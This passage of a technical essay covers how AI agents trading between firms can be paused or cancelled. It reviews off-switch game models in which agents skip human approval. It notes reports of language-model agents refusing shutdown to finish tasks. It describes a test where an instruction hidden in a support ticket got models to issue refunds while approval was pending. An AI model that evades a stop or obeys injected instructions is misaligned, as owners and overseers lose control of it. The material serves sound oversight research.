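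In the original game, the person at the switch may make errors but wants what the robot is trying to provide, whereas a counterparty may want something else. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) developed a model of human irrationality that can also represent this difference in goals. In their model, the person makes the right choice with some probability and the worst choice otherwise. They show that this is equivalent to a perfectly rational person who shares the robot's goal with that probability and otherwise has exactly the opposite goal.

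The same arithmetic can describe the server order. This is an illustration with invented numbers. The buyer's agent considers a purchase worth +10 to the buyer with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the seller holds the switch. The seller's interest agrees with the buyer's with probability *q*. When they agree, the seller lets good purchases through and stops bad ones. When they conflict, it stops the good ones and lets the bad ones through. Deferring to the seller is therefore worth

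0.6 × *q* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *q*) × 10 = 10*q* − 4.

Acting without asking is worth 2, so deferring is at least as good only if *q* is at least 0.6. At *q* = 0.5, deferring is worth 1, the same as the coin. Below 0.4, the buyer would do better to abandon the purchase than let the seller decide.

The required level of agreement rises with the agent's confidence. If the purchase is good with probability 0.9, *q* has to reach 0.9 before deferring is worthwhile. An agent that is nearly sure that a purchase is good should accept a stop only from somebody whose interests it trusts almost completely.

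Most real sellers would like the sale to go through whatever it is worth to the buyer. If the seller never presses the switch, the buyer still gets 2. But the seller might press it when another customer offers more. The buyer learns nothing from this about whether the purchase is good, so the switch works like the lightning strike and makes deferring worth less than 2.

So the off-switch game is a poor argument for giving a counterparty a switch. It explains why an agent should submit to its own owner, whose interests it serves. The seller has to justify a switch as protection for itself, and the buyer may accept that in exchange for the power to pause the seller's agent. At *q* = 0.5, the seller's switch leaves the buyer worse off by 1, so the exchange is worthwhile for the buyer if that power is worth more than 1 to it.

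An agent also has to identify who sent each stop message. If it treats every one as guidance from its owner, it will give in to a seller who is only bargaining.

### Hidden information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that an agent can be right not to defer even to a perfectly rational human with the same goal.

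In their main example, a person wants an agent to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the agent knows whether the deletion code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs, while not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
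| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person learns nothing from the question about the type of code. The person's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The pair do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The agent then bypasses the switch in half of all cases, but the person knows that any question concerns modern code, and the average rises to 7/4 for both of them.

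Garber and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, because that side can then make every decision. This is rarely true of a buyer and a seller. The buyer knows how many servers it needs, the seller knows what is in stock, and neither tells the other everything.

Sharing more information helps, but it doesn't always make an agent more willing to wait. A second version of the file example has three possible operating systems. When the person learns the full version number instead of only its first digit, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the agent asks about one type of code instead of both. A limited channel for messages can have the same effect. A marketplace that gave both parties a better view of each other's progress could therefore improve their deals while also leading agents to take more steps without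 permission.

These results assume that the two sides want the same outcome, decide once, and can consult each other at no cost. A buyer and a seller who want different things would have reasons to mislead each other, and the model doesn't include those.

### Several agents

With two agents, each one's willingness to wait can depend on the other. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two agents and one human. Each agent can choose between two actions or ask the human to choose. The paper calls the system corrigible, meaning open to human correction, if its only Nash equilibrium has both agents asking. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice.

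Dable-Heath and colleagues found that, in some regions of the model, agents that were unsure whether their interests conflicted became more inclined to ask the human for approval as the human became less reliable. They attribute this to the interaction between the agents and consider it hard to predict by intuition. Frequent requests for approval are therefore weak evidence that the approvals are sound.

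*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines whether agents that would each defer when alone still defer together. The answer depends on how their actions combine. If the value of both actions is the sum of their separate values, as with a purchase of servers and an unrelated purchase of office chairs, agents that would defer alone also defer together.

In their example of failure, a firm runs two advertising campaigns, each managed by its own agent, and one marketing manager can stop either. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, so their combined profit isn't the sum of what each would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. With the other campaign switched off, each agent slightly prefers asking the manager (0.49) to launching (0.48).

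With both agents active, the first expects a payoff of 0.39 if both ask the manager, but 0.41 if it launches its campaign while the second asks. Once the first has launched, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from asking, so it launches too. The first then expects −0.10, and neither can do better by changing its choice alone. Each agent avoids asking because the manager might respond by running only the other agent's campaign.

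A very small interaction between two agents' actions can be enough to stop one of them from deferring. In another of their examples, an agent defers as long as the expected value of its action is between −0.5 and 0.5. Its action alone is worth 0.4, so it defers. If the other agent's action adds a bonus of 0.15, the value rises to 0.55 and the agent acts without asking. The server order has many such links. For example, a warehouse reservation is worth having only if the sale goes ahead. Two owners who have each tested their agents alone therefore can't conclude that the agents will wait for approval when they interact.

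Agrawal and colleagues model a single human overseer and leave cases with several principals to future work, which they expect to be harder. They also mention that other researchers have observed language-model agents that, to finish a task, refused to shut down even when explicitly instructed to.

Some guarantees still hold when the parties deal repeatedly. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model an agent that chooses at every step between acting and asking, while a human chooses between trusting and overseeing. The human can intervene only if the agent asks. Their main theorem is that whenever the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the human doesn't lose, provided two conditions hold. The players' incentives must form a potential game, in which any gain that one player makes by changing its own behaviour raises a shared quantity by the same amount, and the human must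 get no separate benefit from being asked.

The guarantee weakens as interests diverge. If each player's reward at each step has a shared part and a private part no larger than *κ*, the human's loss can reach 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight the players give the next step relative to the present one. With *κ* = 1 and *γ* = 0.9, the limit is 40. When a buyer and a seller haggle over price, each dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses, so the private part is most of the reward and the limit rules out very little. Overman and Bayati tested the idea on tool-use tasks and saw fewer safety violations, but a language model also played the human, and both players trained on the same reward.

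None of these models includes two owners who can each stop the other's agent. They give reasons for caution, but anyone designing a stop right between firms has to rely on the cost model and on judgement.

### Designs between a free hand and a veto

In *From Emergence to Reversibility*, Han and Boyle (2026) propose separating the right to restrict a group of agents from the right to restore it. A restriction that the parties have authorised in advance for a specified risk would take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards. Restarting would require new evidence and independent approval. They argue that evidence too weak to justify renewed cooperation can still justify a narrow emergency stop.

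The cost model supports this as long as the pause costs little. Suppose an hour's pause costs the parties 1 in total, instead of 10, and is long enough to find any fault. The joint threshold then falls to 1.1%, exactly the level at which the self-interested buyer wanted to stop. A threshold that low is wasteful for a cancellation but can be sensible for a short pause.

One option is to let either party pause the interaction but require both to agree before it resumes. This protects a party that has found something alarming, but it also lets that party turn a pause into a cancellation by never agreeing, so the leverage problem returns at the restart. Han and Boyle's independent approval would deal with this if the parties can find a neutral approver, perhaps the marketplace. Han and Boyle acknowledge that such rights are hardest to allocate when the agents belong to several organisations,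 because no administrator controls every copy of an agent or every channel through which it acts.

Software built to keep a system running can also undo a pause. Han and Boyle describe delivery agents whose supervisor closes a region by withholding new routes. Some of the agents have learned to store old routes and others to repair broken connections, so lorries keep entering the closed region although no agent has exceeded its permissions. A connection that the supervisor cut on purpose looks to a repair agent like any other fault. Han and Boyle suggest that repair agents should only propose repairs, leaving approval to a supervisory process that the agents cannot modify. In the server order, the seller's system might treat the buyer's pause as a network failure and send the order again by another route. A pause notice therefore needs a form that the other side's recovery software recognises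 as deliberate.

**Pauses that expire.** A time limit on a pause prevents indefinite delay and lets the seller know how long to hold the stock. If the session resumes automatically when the limit expires, a real danger resumes too if the responsible person hasn't seen the alert, but if the session ends automatically, a party can escape the deal by waiting. A sensible compromise is to allow one short pause for any reason, so that a party can't string several together, and to require evidence for an extension, because a longer pause does more harm. For example, if the danger would cause 100 units of harm, an hour's pause that causes 1 unit is justified by a risk of roughly 1%, and a day's pause that causes 10 units by a risk of roughly 10%.

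The party that stops an interaction could give a reason from an agreed list, such as a wrong quantity, a doubtful identity or a suspected intrusion. A seller that knows the quantity is wrong can correct it in seconds. A record of reasons can also reveal whether a party reports an intrusion every time prices move. But a reason is easy to invent, and a detailed one can reveal to an attacker what the other side has noticed. It makes sense to require a category at the time of the stop and leave the proof for the review.

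**Deposits and compensation.** If the buyer has to pay the seller's 9 whenever its stop proves mistaken, its own cost rises from 1 to 10 and its threshold rises from 1.1% to the joint 10%. A deposit makes the buyer's promise to pay credible when the seller doesn't know the buyer or can't easily sue it. The payment has to match the seller's loss, because a penalty of 50 would raise the threshold to 36% and discourage stops that both parties should want.

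A stop that turns out to be unnecessary isn't always "wrongful". At a 10% threshold, nine out of ten stops made right at the threshold will turn out to have been unnecessary, though each was the correct decision. Compensation should cover the seller's loss without treating the buyer as having misbehaved. Whether a court would award more depends on the contract and the law. Deposits also favour firms with spare cash, and they worsen delays when the harm falls on outsiders. A party that bears little of the harm already waits too long to stop, and a charge for stopping makes it wait longer. Stops to protect third parties should probably be free, at least when the party had honest grounds.

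**A right that narrows.** The parties could also let the stop right shrink as they make commitments. With *L* fixed at 90 and invented costs, the server order might look like this:

| Stage | Joint cost of a mistaken stop | Risk that justifies a stop | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents are still negotiating | 1 | 1.1% | Either party may pause or leave without a reason |
| The warehouse has reserved the servers | 10 | 10% | Either party may pause briefly, with a reason, and pays the holding cost if mistaken |
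| The servers are on the lorry | 60 | 40% | Either party may pause only for listed dangers, such as fraud or a safety defect |

This design answers the objection about reliance better than the others, because it protects the seller as soon as the seller spends money. It is also the easiest to manipulate, since a seller who wants to trap a buyer can have its agent reserve the stock within a second of the first agreement. The rules can discourage this by counting only commitments that the other party knew about, and by setting a minimum period, say an hour, in which the broad right applies however fast the agents work. After that period, the right could narrow at a commit point, where an action becomes impossible for one party alone to undo, but only if the agent about to pass that point had given notice.

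## Stopping a task that is half done

A buyer with the right to stop an order still needs the seller's software to stop it. The seller's agent receives the stop request as a message about a running task. The effect of that message depends on the protocol that carries it and on how much of the work is already done.

### Cancelling a task in A2A

Version 1.0 of A2A, the current one, froze on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare. To cancel, the buyer's agent sends a CancelTask call with the task's number. The seller's agent replies with the task and its present state, or with an error. The likely reply depends on the state of the task when the call arrives:

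| State of the task | In the server order | What a cancellation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The seller's agent has the order but hasn't begun | End the task, if the seller's agent complies |
| Working | The seller's agent is arranging the sale | End the task, if the seller's agent complies in time |
| Input required | The seller's agent is waiting for something, such as a delivery address | End the task, if the seller's agent complies |
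| Authentication required | The seller's agent is waiting for the buyer to prove its identity | End the task, if the seller's agent complies |
| Completed, failed, canceled or rejected | The task is over | Nothing; the reply is an error, "task not cancelable" |

A ninth state, "unspecified", is a technical placeholder. None of the nine is a pause that the buyer can order. The two waiting states are similar to a pause, but the seller's agent enters them only when it needs something.

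The buyer also can't cancel part of a task. If it wants 12 servers instead of 20, it can send another message while the task is open, but the seller's agent may refuse the change. Once the task is complete, another message produces an error, so the buyer has to open a new task to return the extra eight servers.

The buyer's agent may not have the task number it needs to cancel a task. By default, an A2A agent that sends work gets no answer until the task ends or needs input, a setting that Ghumare considers wrong for long jobs. An agent that keeps this default and doesn't stream updates may have no task number when cancelling would help most. It could still look for the task with the protocol's ListTasks call, which the Agentic AI Foundation's guide includes.

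Even when the seller's agent accepts a cancellation, the buyer can't be sure that the work has stopped. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a technical reference for the A2A protocol, tells developers to expect no more updates about a cancelled task, if the agent supports cancellation. The buyer would therefore receive no updates whether or not the work had stopped. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, the documentation of one company's A2A software, warns that a "canceled" status acknowledges the intention to cancel and doesn't prove that an active worker has stopped.

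Products also differ in how they reply to a request to cancel a task that has already ended. Ghumare describes an error, while Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* documents a tool that returns the final state unchanged. The buyer's software has to recognise both replies as meaning that the cancellation came too late.

### Cancelling a request or a task in MCP

An agent can use another firm's system as a tool through MCP. If the warehouse firm offered its stock database as a tool instead of running an agent, the seller's agent could reserve the servers through MCP. The current version, 2026-07-28, has separate procedures for cancelling a single request and cancelling a long-running task (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

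The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) covers single requests. The client, here the seller's agent, sends a notice with the request's number and, optionally, a reason. Over the web, the client instead closes the connection on which it was waiting for the answer, and the server is required to treat that as a cancellation. It is strongly recommended but not required that the server then stop processing, free the resources it was using and send no response. The server may ignore the notice if the request is unknown, already finished or impossible to cancel.

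Cancelling by closing the connection is easy, but a network fault can then cancel a reservation that the seller wanted. A late answer is more dangerous, because the client should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled. If the warehouse's system finished first, that response may be the only notice that it has set aside 20 servers. After each cancellation, the seller's software should therefore check separately whether the reservation was made.

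Long-running tasks follow an optional extension, which was proposed in April 2026 in *SEP-2663* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) and is now final. A task can be working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled. To cancel a task, the client sends a "tasks/cancel" request with the task's number, and the server must acknowledge it with an empty reply. But the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* states, "A server is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may stay in the working state after the acknowledgement, and it may end as completed. The client can keep checking the task's state, but it may also delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. A seller's agent that deletes this information can lose the easiest way to find out what the warehouse did.

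In the November 2025 version, the server answered a cancellation with the task's current state. Chang and McCaffrey dropped this because a separate program often decides whether and when to stop, so the returned state would usually have matched the next status check. The empty reply that replaced it is less likely to mislead, but it gives the client no sign that the server can't stop the task, whereas A2A has an error for that case.

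Many servers can't tie a task to the party that created it. In the same proposal, Chang and McCaffrey point out that the task's number is then the only protection, so anyone who obtains it could cancel the task. They removed the command that listed tasks because it would have revealed these numbers. If a seller writes task numbers into a shared log, anyone who can read the log may be able to cancel its orders.

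The July release also removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is now independent of the others. A marketplace can still build its own sessions, but an owner can't end all its outstanding work by closing an MCP session and has to cancel each task separately.

### Why an acknowledgement doesn't settle the matter

Both protocols let the side doing the work decide whether to stop. This is reasonable because the message that completes the task may already be on its way when the other side sends a cancellation.

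Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how a truthful confirmation that a task was cancelled can still mislead. A task places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with another provider. The controller then cancels the task, receives a success reply, revokes the original key and sees the local program exit. A remote worker can still complete the reserved transaction because the queue has already accepted the message. In the server order, the warehouse could pack 20 machines after the seller's agent had truthfully reported that its own task was cancelled.

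The risk grows as the task advances. Zhu and Wang note that an agent can often discard a proposed task, but an accepted task may already have entries in a queue, and a task that is nearly done may finish before the cancellation takes effect. They propose a fence, which is a check in the system that carries out the final action, to reject anything that arrives under the cancelled authority. In their tests, a scheduled action went through after the stop in two runs that relied on cancellation alone, but the fence rejected it in two runs that had both. The tests used no outside providers, so they check the logic but not whether a real warehouse or bank would install the fence.

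Their system gives one of three results: everything has stopped, something is still live, or the evidence is insufficient. A missing answer never counts as a successful stop. A buyer's agent could follow the same rule by listing a task as "unknown" until the warehouse and the bank have both confirmed what they did.

### How well agent frameworks stop their own agents

A seller that wants to honour a cancellation needs software that can stop its own agent. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents and found that none reliably stopped an agent.

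Khan judges the frameworks by what a person would expect of a stop button. While the agent waits for approval, no action that needs approval should happen. A rejected action should never happen. After a pause, no completed action should happen again, and once the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout, nothing further should take effect. Khan infers these expectations from function names, documentation and the advice given to developers, since the frameworks don't formally promise any of them. Khan therefore calls the failures a mismatch of expectations and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

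The tests used no AI model. Khan wrote small programs in which a log entry stood for an outside action such as a payment, and decided beforehand that the framework would fail if the entry appeared when it shouldn't have. Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

| Framework and version | Does another action run during an approval pause? | Does a completed action run again afterwards? | Does work outlive a cancellation? | Does an action finish after a reported timeout? |
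|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | It has no approval before the action | No result | Yes, on a worker thread | No, but the action finishes before the timeout appears |
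| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Actions that run during a pause.** Suppose the seller's agent asks a manager to approve an order and, in the same step, sends the reservation to the warehouse. The order waits for approval, but the reservation goes ahead. Khan calls this a sibling leak. It occurred in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. The reservation takes effect before the framework returns control, so the manager can't prevent it by answering quickly.

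Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out when the leak occurs. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 independent actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. A developer can therefore avoid this leak in LangGraph by keeping consequential actions out of any step that asks for approval.

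Many tools run on a worker thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. The five Python frameworks could report that they had cancelled a run while the thread went on to complete its action. In three of them, Khan also tested tools that hand control back to the framework while they wait, and those stopped properly. In LangGraph.js, even tools of this kind continued, because of how JavaScript handles such work. Two tools that look identical to an operator can therefore respond differently to the same stop button.

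An action can still take effect after it times out. A seller might allow 30 seconds for a server reservation and tell the buyer it failed when the time runs out, but the servers could be reserved a moment later. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout of their own for a whole run, so Khan used the programming language's ordinary time limits. OpenAI's framework avoided the problem by rejecting time limits on tools it couldn't interrupt. CrewAI made the caller wait past the deadline until the action was complete.

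Both versions of LangGraph restart a paused step from its beginning. If the seller's agent reserves 20 servers and then asks for approval in the same step, it can reserve another 20 once approval is given. The frameworks by LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI save the completed work and don't repeat it.

A more robust execution system solves only part of this problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records each completed step of a long job so that it can recover after a crash. Temporal didn't repeat the completed action, but an action in parallel with the approval request still ran during the pause. Cancellation worked only if the tool reported back regularly, because Temporal delivers the cancellation message when the tool reports. Temporal documents this behavior and doesn't imply that one waiting branch pauses the others.

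### How often the failures would matter

An approval leak can occur only when a model plans the sensitive action alongside others. Khan tested five models on ten tasks written to make this possible, running each task 100 times. GPT-4o combined the calls in 14% of the runs in which it called the sensitive tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. DeepSeek's models almost never did so through either of the two services Khan used. Results for Gemini and Llama varied by service. Llama 3.3, for example, almost never combined calls through one service but did so in 8% of usable runs through another.

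Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and used the three tasks most likely to cause trouble. An action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama, 26 for Claude and none for DeepSeek. This happened whenever a model combined the calls. The pattern was the same for GPT-4o in LlamaIndex Workflows and LangGraph.js.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary business. On τ-bench, a separate set of simulated retail and airline tasks, the models mostly gathered information in parallel and acted one step at a time. None of the 71 batches that contained a sensitive action also contained a harmless look-up, although 9 of GPT-4o's 52 combined two sensitive actions. But when Khan chose tasks that needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. The seller's agent has a task of this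 kind whenever it must reserve stock and confirm an order. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its rates may not apply to newer models, but the failures in the frameworks don't depend on the model.

A counterparty could also provoke the leak. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket. GPT-4o followed it by combining the refund with look-ups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. In all 121 runs, the refund went out while the framework was waiting for a person's decision. A dishonest buyer's message may therefore get past the approval step that a seller installed to protect itself from such buyers.

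There is less evidence from actual use. Khan found 13 relevant bug reports from outside developers. Six concern repeated work, and two concern work that continued after it was cancelled. The other five concern frameworks that mishandle simultaneous approval requests, but none describes an action that took effect while somebody was still deciding whether to approve it.

### An external gate and its limits

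Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must admit every outside action before it happens. While a run is paused, SoundGate holds all its outside actions, and a rejection cancels them. It detects a repeated action by its identity and blocks the second copy. It also rejects anything a run submits after being cancelled.

With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked an action, and the gate blocked the failures that Khan had measured in all six frameworks. It added about a millisecond to each action on τ-bench and didn't refuse any legitimate one. Khan checked the design with formal methods, compared it with the working code over 12 million operations, and found no difference between the two. This is strong testing, but Khan acknowledges that it doesn't prove the code is correct.

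The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to it, that tool can still act during a pause. Network controls can close many such gaps, but a malicious tool might use shared files or memory instead. The gate can't check whether a person's approval is wise, and it doesn't reverse actions that span several stages. Khan left out closed commercial agent platforms because outsiders can't inspect how they run.

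A larger limit for the server order is that each gate belongs to one party. The buyer's gate can hold back the buyer's payment, but the warehouse reservation never passes through it. The seller and the warehouse would each need their own gate. If the seller had one, its reply to a cancellation could at least mean that the seller's agent would send nothing further, but the gate couldn't stop a message already in the warehouse's queue.

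### When nobody may leave alone

Database engineers faced a similar problem when one transaction had to change several databases. Their standard solution, two-phase commit, ensures that either all the changes happen or none do.

In the first phase, a coordinator asks every participant whether it can complete its part. A participant that votes yes sets aside whatever it needs and promises to follow the coordinator's decision. In the second phase, the coordinator tells everyone to commit if all the votes were yes, and to abort if any was no.

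Suppose the marketplace coordinates the server order. The buyer votes yes by setting aside $18,000, the seller by accepting the terms, and the warehouse by locking 20 servers. If the buyer notices that the quantity is wrong before it votes, it can vote no, and everyone loses a little time at most. After voting yes, it can't withdraw on its own, because the marketplace may already have told the warehouse to commit.

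If the marketplace's system fails after it has collected the votes, the money and the servers stay locked. The participants can then check with one another. If one of them hasn't voted yes, they can safely abort, and if one has heard the decision, the others can follow it. But if all voted yes and none has heard the decision, they have to wait. A warehouse that gives up and releases the servers may later find that the buyer's bank has paid.

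Two-phase commit therefore lets each owner withdraw up to a definite moment, but not afterwards. This suits databases that hold their locks for a fraction of a second, but it suits separate firms poorly because an outage at the marketplace or a slow customer could tie up a seller's stock. An expiry time on the seller's vote would free the stock, but it would also let the seller abort alone after voting yes, and the buyer's yes might arrive just after the seller's had expired.

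### When each step takes effect at once

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described an alternative in 1987 for transactions that run too long to keep everything locked. In a saga, each step commits as soon as it finishes, and each has a compensating step that offsets it. If *T*₁ is the reservation, *T*₂ the payment and *T*₃ the dispatch, a saga that fails at *T*₃ runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁,

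where *C*₂ refunds the payment and *C*₁ releases the servers. The saga either completes every step or compensates, in reverse order, for those it has completed. Garcia-Molina and Salem also allowed a saga to recover forwards by restarting from a saved point and finishing the job. This is sometimes the better choice. Once the lorry is close to the buyer, delivering 20 servers and collecting eight may cost less than turning it round.

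Nobody stays blocked for long, but others can see and act on the unfinished work. While the reservation stands, the warehouse may turn away another customer, who doesn't come back when the servers become free.

In the original design, a saga runs in one database system, which stores the compensating steps and can retry them until they succeed. In the server order, nobody has that control. The buyer can ask for *C*₁, but only the warehouse can carry it out, and the warehouse deals with the seller. Each firm has to agree in advance to compensate for its own step, and the seller needs to know what happens if the warehouse refuses after the seller has refunded the buyer.

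Compensation can also go wrong in the ways Khan measured. If a framework restarts a step that contains a refund, the seller may pay the buyer twice. Every refund and release therefore needs a unique identifier so the receiving system can recognise a repeat.

Some steps have no compensating action. Even if the seller deletes data that the buyer's agent disclosed, the buyer can't confirm that nobody read it. No later action can fully undo the effects of an email that led somebody to turn down another offer, the deletion of a file with no backup, or a missed deadline. Money may make up for part of the loss without restoring the earlier position. The practical answer is to put such steps as late as possible. This is awkward in a purchase, because the buyer often has to disclose something just to get a price.

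### The server order, minute by minute

In this version of the example, the buyer's agent opens the task at 10:00 (all times are invented). The warehouse reserves the servers at 10:04, and the buyer's bank sets the money aside at 10:06. The lorry leaves at 8:00 the next morning, when the seller also collects the payment. The table shows what each owner can physically do alone, even if it may owe the other something afterwards.

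| The stop arrives | The buyer alone can | The seller alone can | Somebody else has to |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 10:03, before the reservation | Withdraw its agent and authorise no payment | End the task without contacting the warehouse | Do nothing |
| At 10:05, after the reservation | Withdraw its agent and authorise no payment | Refuse to go on with the sale | Release the servers (the warehouse) |
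| At 11:06, after the payment approval | Prevent further payments | Decline to collect the money and withhold its dispatch order | Free the $18,000 (the seller or the bank) and release the servers (the warehouse) |
| At 9:00 the next day, after dispatch | Refuse the delivery | Refund the money | Turn the lorry round (the carrier) |

At 10:03, nothing outside the two agents has changed, so either owner can stop the interaction alone. The buyer should still send a cancellation rather than just close its agent, because otherwise the seller's agent might reserve the servers a minute later.

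Two minutes later, the buyer can still keep its money but can't free the stock. Its cancellation goes to the seller's agent, which must then send its own cancellation to the warehouse. The buyer doesn't have the ID number of the warehouse's task and may not know that the task exists. If the seller's agent acknowledges the first cancellation but fails to send the second, the buyer sees a cancelled task while the warehouse keeps holding the servers.

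When somebody at the buying company notices the mistake at 11:06, the seller can decline to collect the money, but the buyer usually has to wait for the seller or the bank to lift the hold. Whether the buyer can cancel the task also depends on when the seller's agent counts it as complete. A cancellation request returns an error if the agent marked the task as completed when the bank approved the payment, but it may succeed if the agent keeps the task open until delivery. The buyer should therefore establish at the start which event will complete the task.

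After dispatch, a cancellation can only start steps to offset what has already been done. The buyer can refuse the delivery, but the 20 servers would still be in transit and the seller would still have the payment. A partial return is probably better for both parties. The buyer would keep 12 servers at $900 each, for $10,800, and get back $7,200 for the other eight, minus the cost of collecting them.

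A cancellation sent at 10:03 can arrive at 10:05. If the seller makes the reservation between those times, the buyer will believe the task stopped before the reservation, and the seller will believe it stopped after. A rule based on arrival time is easier for the seller to follow. A rule based on sending time protects the buyer from a slow network, but it also lets the buyer backdate a cancellation unless a third party, such as the marketplace, records the time.

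### Safe stopping points

The parties can build safe stopping points into the work, where an interruption leaves no action half done. In the server order, one such point comes after the agents agree on a price and before the seller contacts the warehouse. The seller's agent would check for a cancellation there, complete the reservation as a single unit, and check again before asking for payment.

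The protocols already let an agent pause a task to ask for confirmation. In A2A, the seller's agent can put the task into the "input required" state and wait for the buyer to confirm. In the current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can likewise return a question in the middle of a request. In the MCP announcement of the July release, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase gives examples such as confirming the cost of a new project or a command that would delete data.

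A stop request that arrives between two checks has to wait for the next one. If an agent checks every ten minutes, the average wait is five minutes and the longest is ten, which is too long if the agent is leaking customer data. Extra checks shorten the wait but slow down every order, including the great majority that nobody wants to stop. They also prevent the agent from doing several things at once, since Khan's results suggest that a sensitive action should wait until the step with the approval request is over. If a person must approve each check, they may start doing so without reading.

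### Clearance periods

A clearance period is a fixed time between an agreement and its first effect when either owner can cancel without having to compensate for anything. If the period lasts two hours from 10:06, the buyer who notices the mistake an hour later can cancel the order for 20 and place one for 12.

This works only if the seller's systems actually hold the action back. If the warehouse has already moved the machines to the loading bay, the seller is only promising free compensation. The period must also be longer than the buyer normally takes to notice a mistake. An hour starting at 10:00, when the agent opened the task, would have been slightly too short here.

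At 10% annual interest, waiting a day with $18,000 tied up costs about $5. The price risk is larger, because if the market price fell 3%, the buyer could save $540 by cancelling and ordering again elsewhere. The seller also has to hold stock for a sale that may not happen. For something that loses its value within minutes, such as a short burst of computing capacity, a clearance period can defeat the purpose of the purchase. A clearance period also doesn't protect information that the agents exchanged before it began.

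Cancellation periods along a chain have to be coordinated. If the seller waits for the buyer's two hours to pass before starting another two with the warehouse, the order takes four hours. If both periods run at once and end together, the buyer can cancel in the last second and leave the seller bound to the warehouse. The seller is safer if its period with the warehouse ends a little later than the buyer's. If the buyer's ends at 12:06 and the warehouse's at 12:30, the seller has at least 24 minutes to pass on a cancellation.

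### Rollback across firms

Between firms, the rollback infrastructure that Chan and colleagues propose amounts to a saga whose compensating steps the parties agree on in advance. For each action, the seller would list how to offset it, the deadline for doing so and the price. The marketplace could record completed steps and hold some of the money until the deadline passes.

This would be useful at 11:06, when the payment is approved and the warehouse has the order but the lorry hasn't left. The buyer could release both the payment and the order with one instruction, without having to find out who did what. The record would also show whether a reservation or a payment hold remains after a cancellation. The buyer can't learn this from MCP's acknowledgement, which is empty, or from the state that A2A returns.

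Every participating firm would have to build and maintain a way to reverse each action, including in rare cases, and keep detailed records of its dealings. Someone also has to pay for the reversals. If the seller charges 5% for restocking, undoing the whole order costs $900, while returning only the eight extra machines costs $360, so a system that can only reverse entire orders is wasteful. If reversals are free, owners have less reason to check their agents' limits in advance, and a dishonest buyer can order servers, use them for a few days and then blame its agent. A deadline for reversals and a charge that matches the other side's loss reduce both problems, but they also make honest mistakes more expensive.

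## Withdrawing authority that has been passed on

An owner that can't cancel a task in time can try to take away the authority behind it. At 11:06, the buyer could revoke the credential that its purchasing agent uses to authorise payments. This would prevent new payments, but other parties have already started work that no longer depends on the credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted. The service that carries out the request must cooperate to prevent it from taking effect.

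Work can outlive a revoked credential in at least five ways:

| What survives | In the server order | Why revoking the buyer's credential doesn't end it |
|---|---|---|
| Derived credential | The purchasing agent has obtained a second credential for a sub-agent that tracks deliveries | The second credential may have its own expiry date and stay valid |
| Cached permission | The marketplace checked at 10:00 that the agent may buy, and stored the answer | The marketplace relies on the stored answer until it checks again |
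| Queued message | The seller's request is waiting in the warehouse's queue | The warehouse never checks the buyer's credential |
| Scheduled job | The seller's software will collect the payment at 8:00 the next morning | The job runs under the seller's credential |
| Reservation | The warehouse has set aside 20 servers | The entry in the warehouse's database needs no further permission |

### Revoking a token

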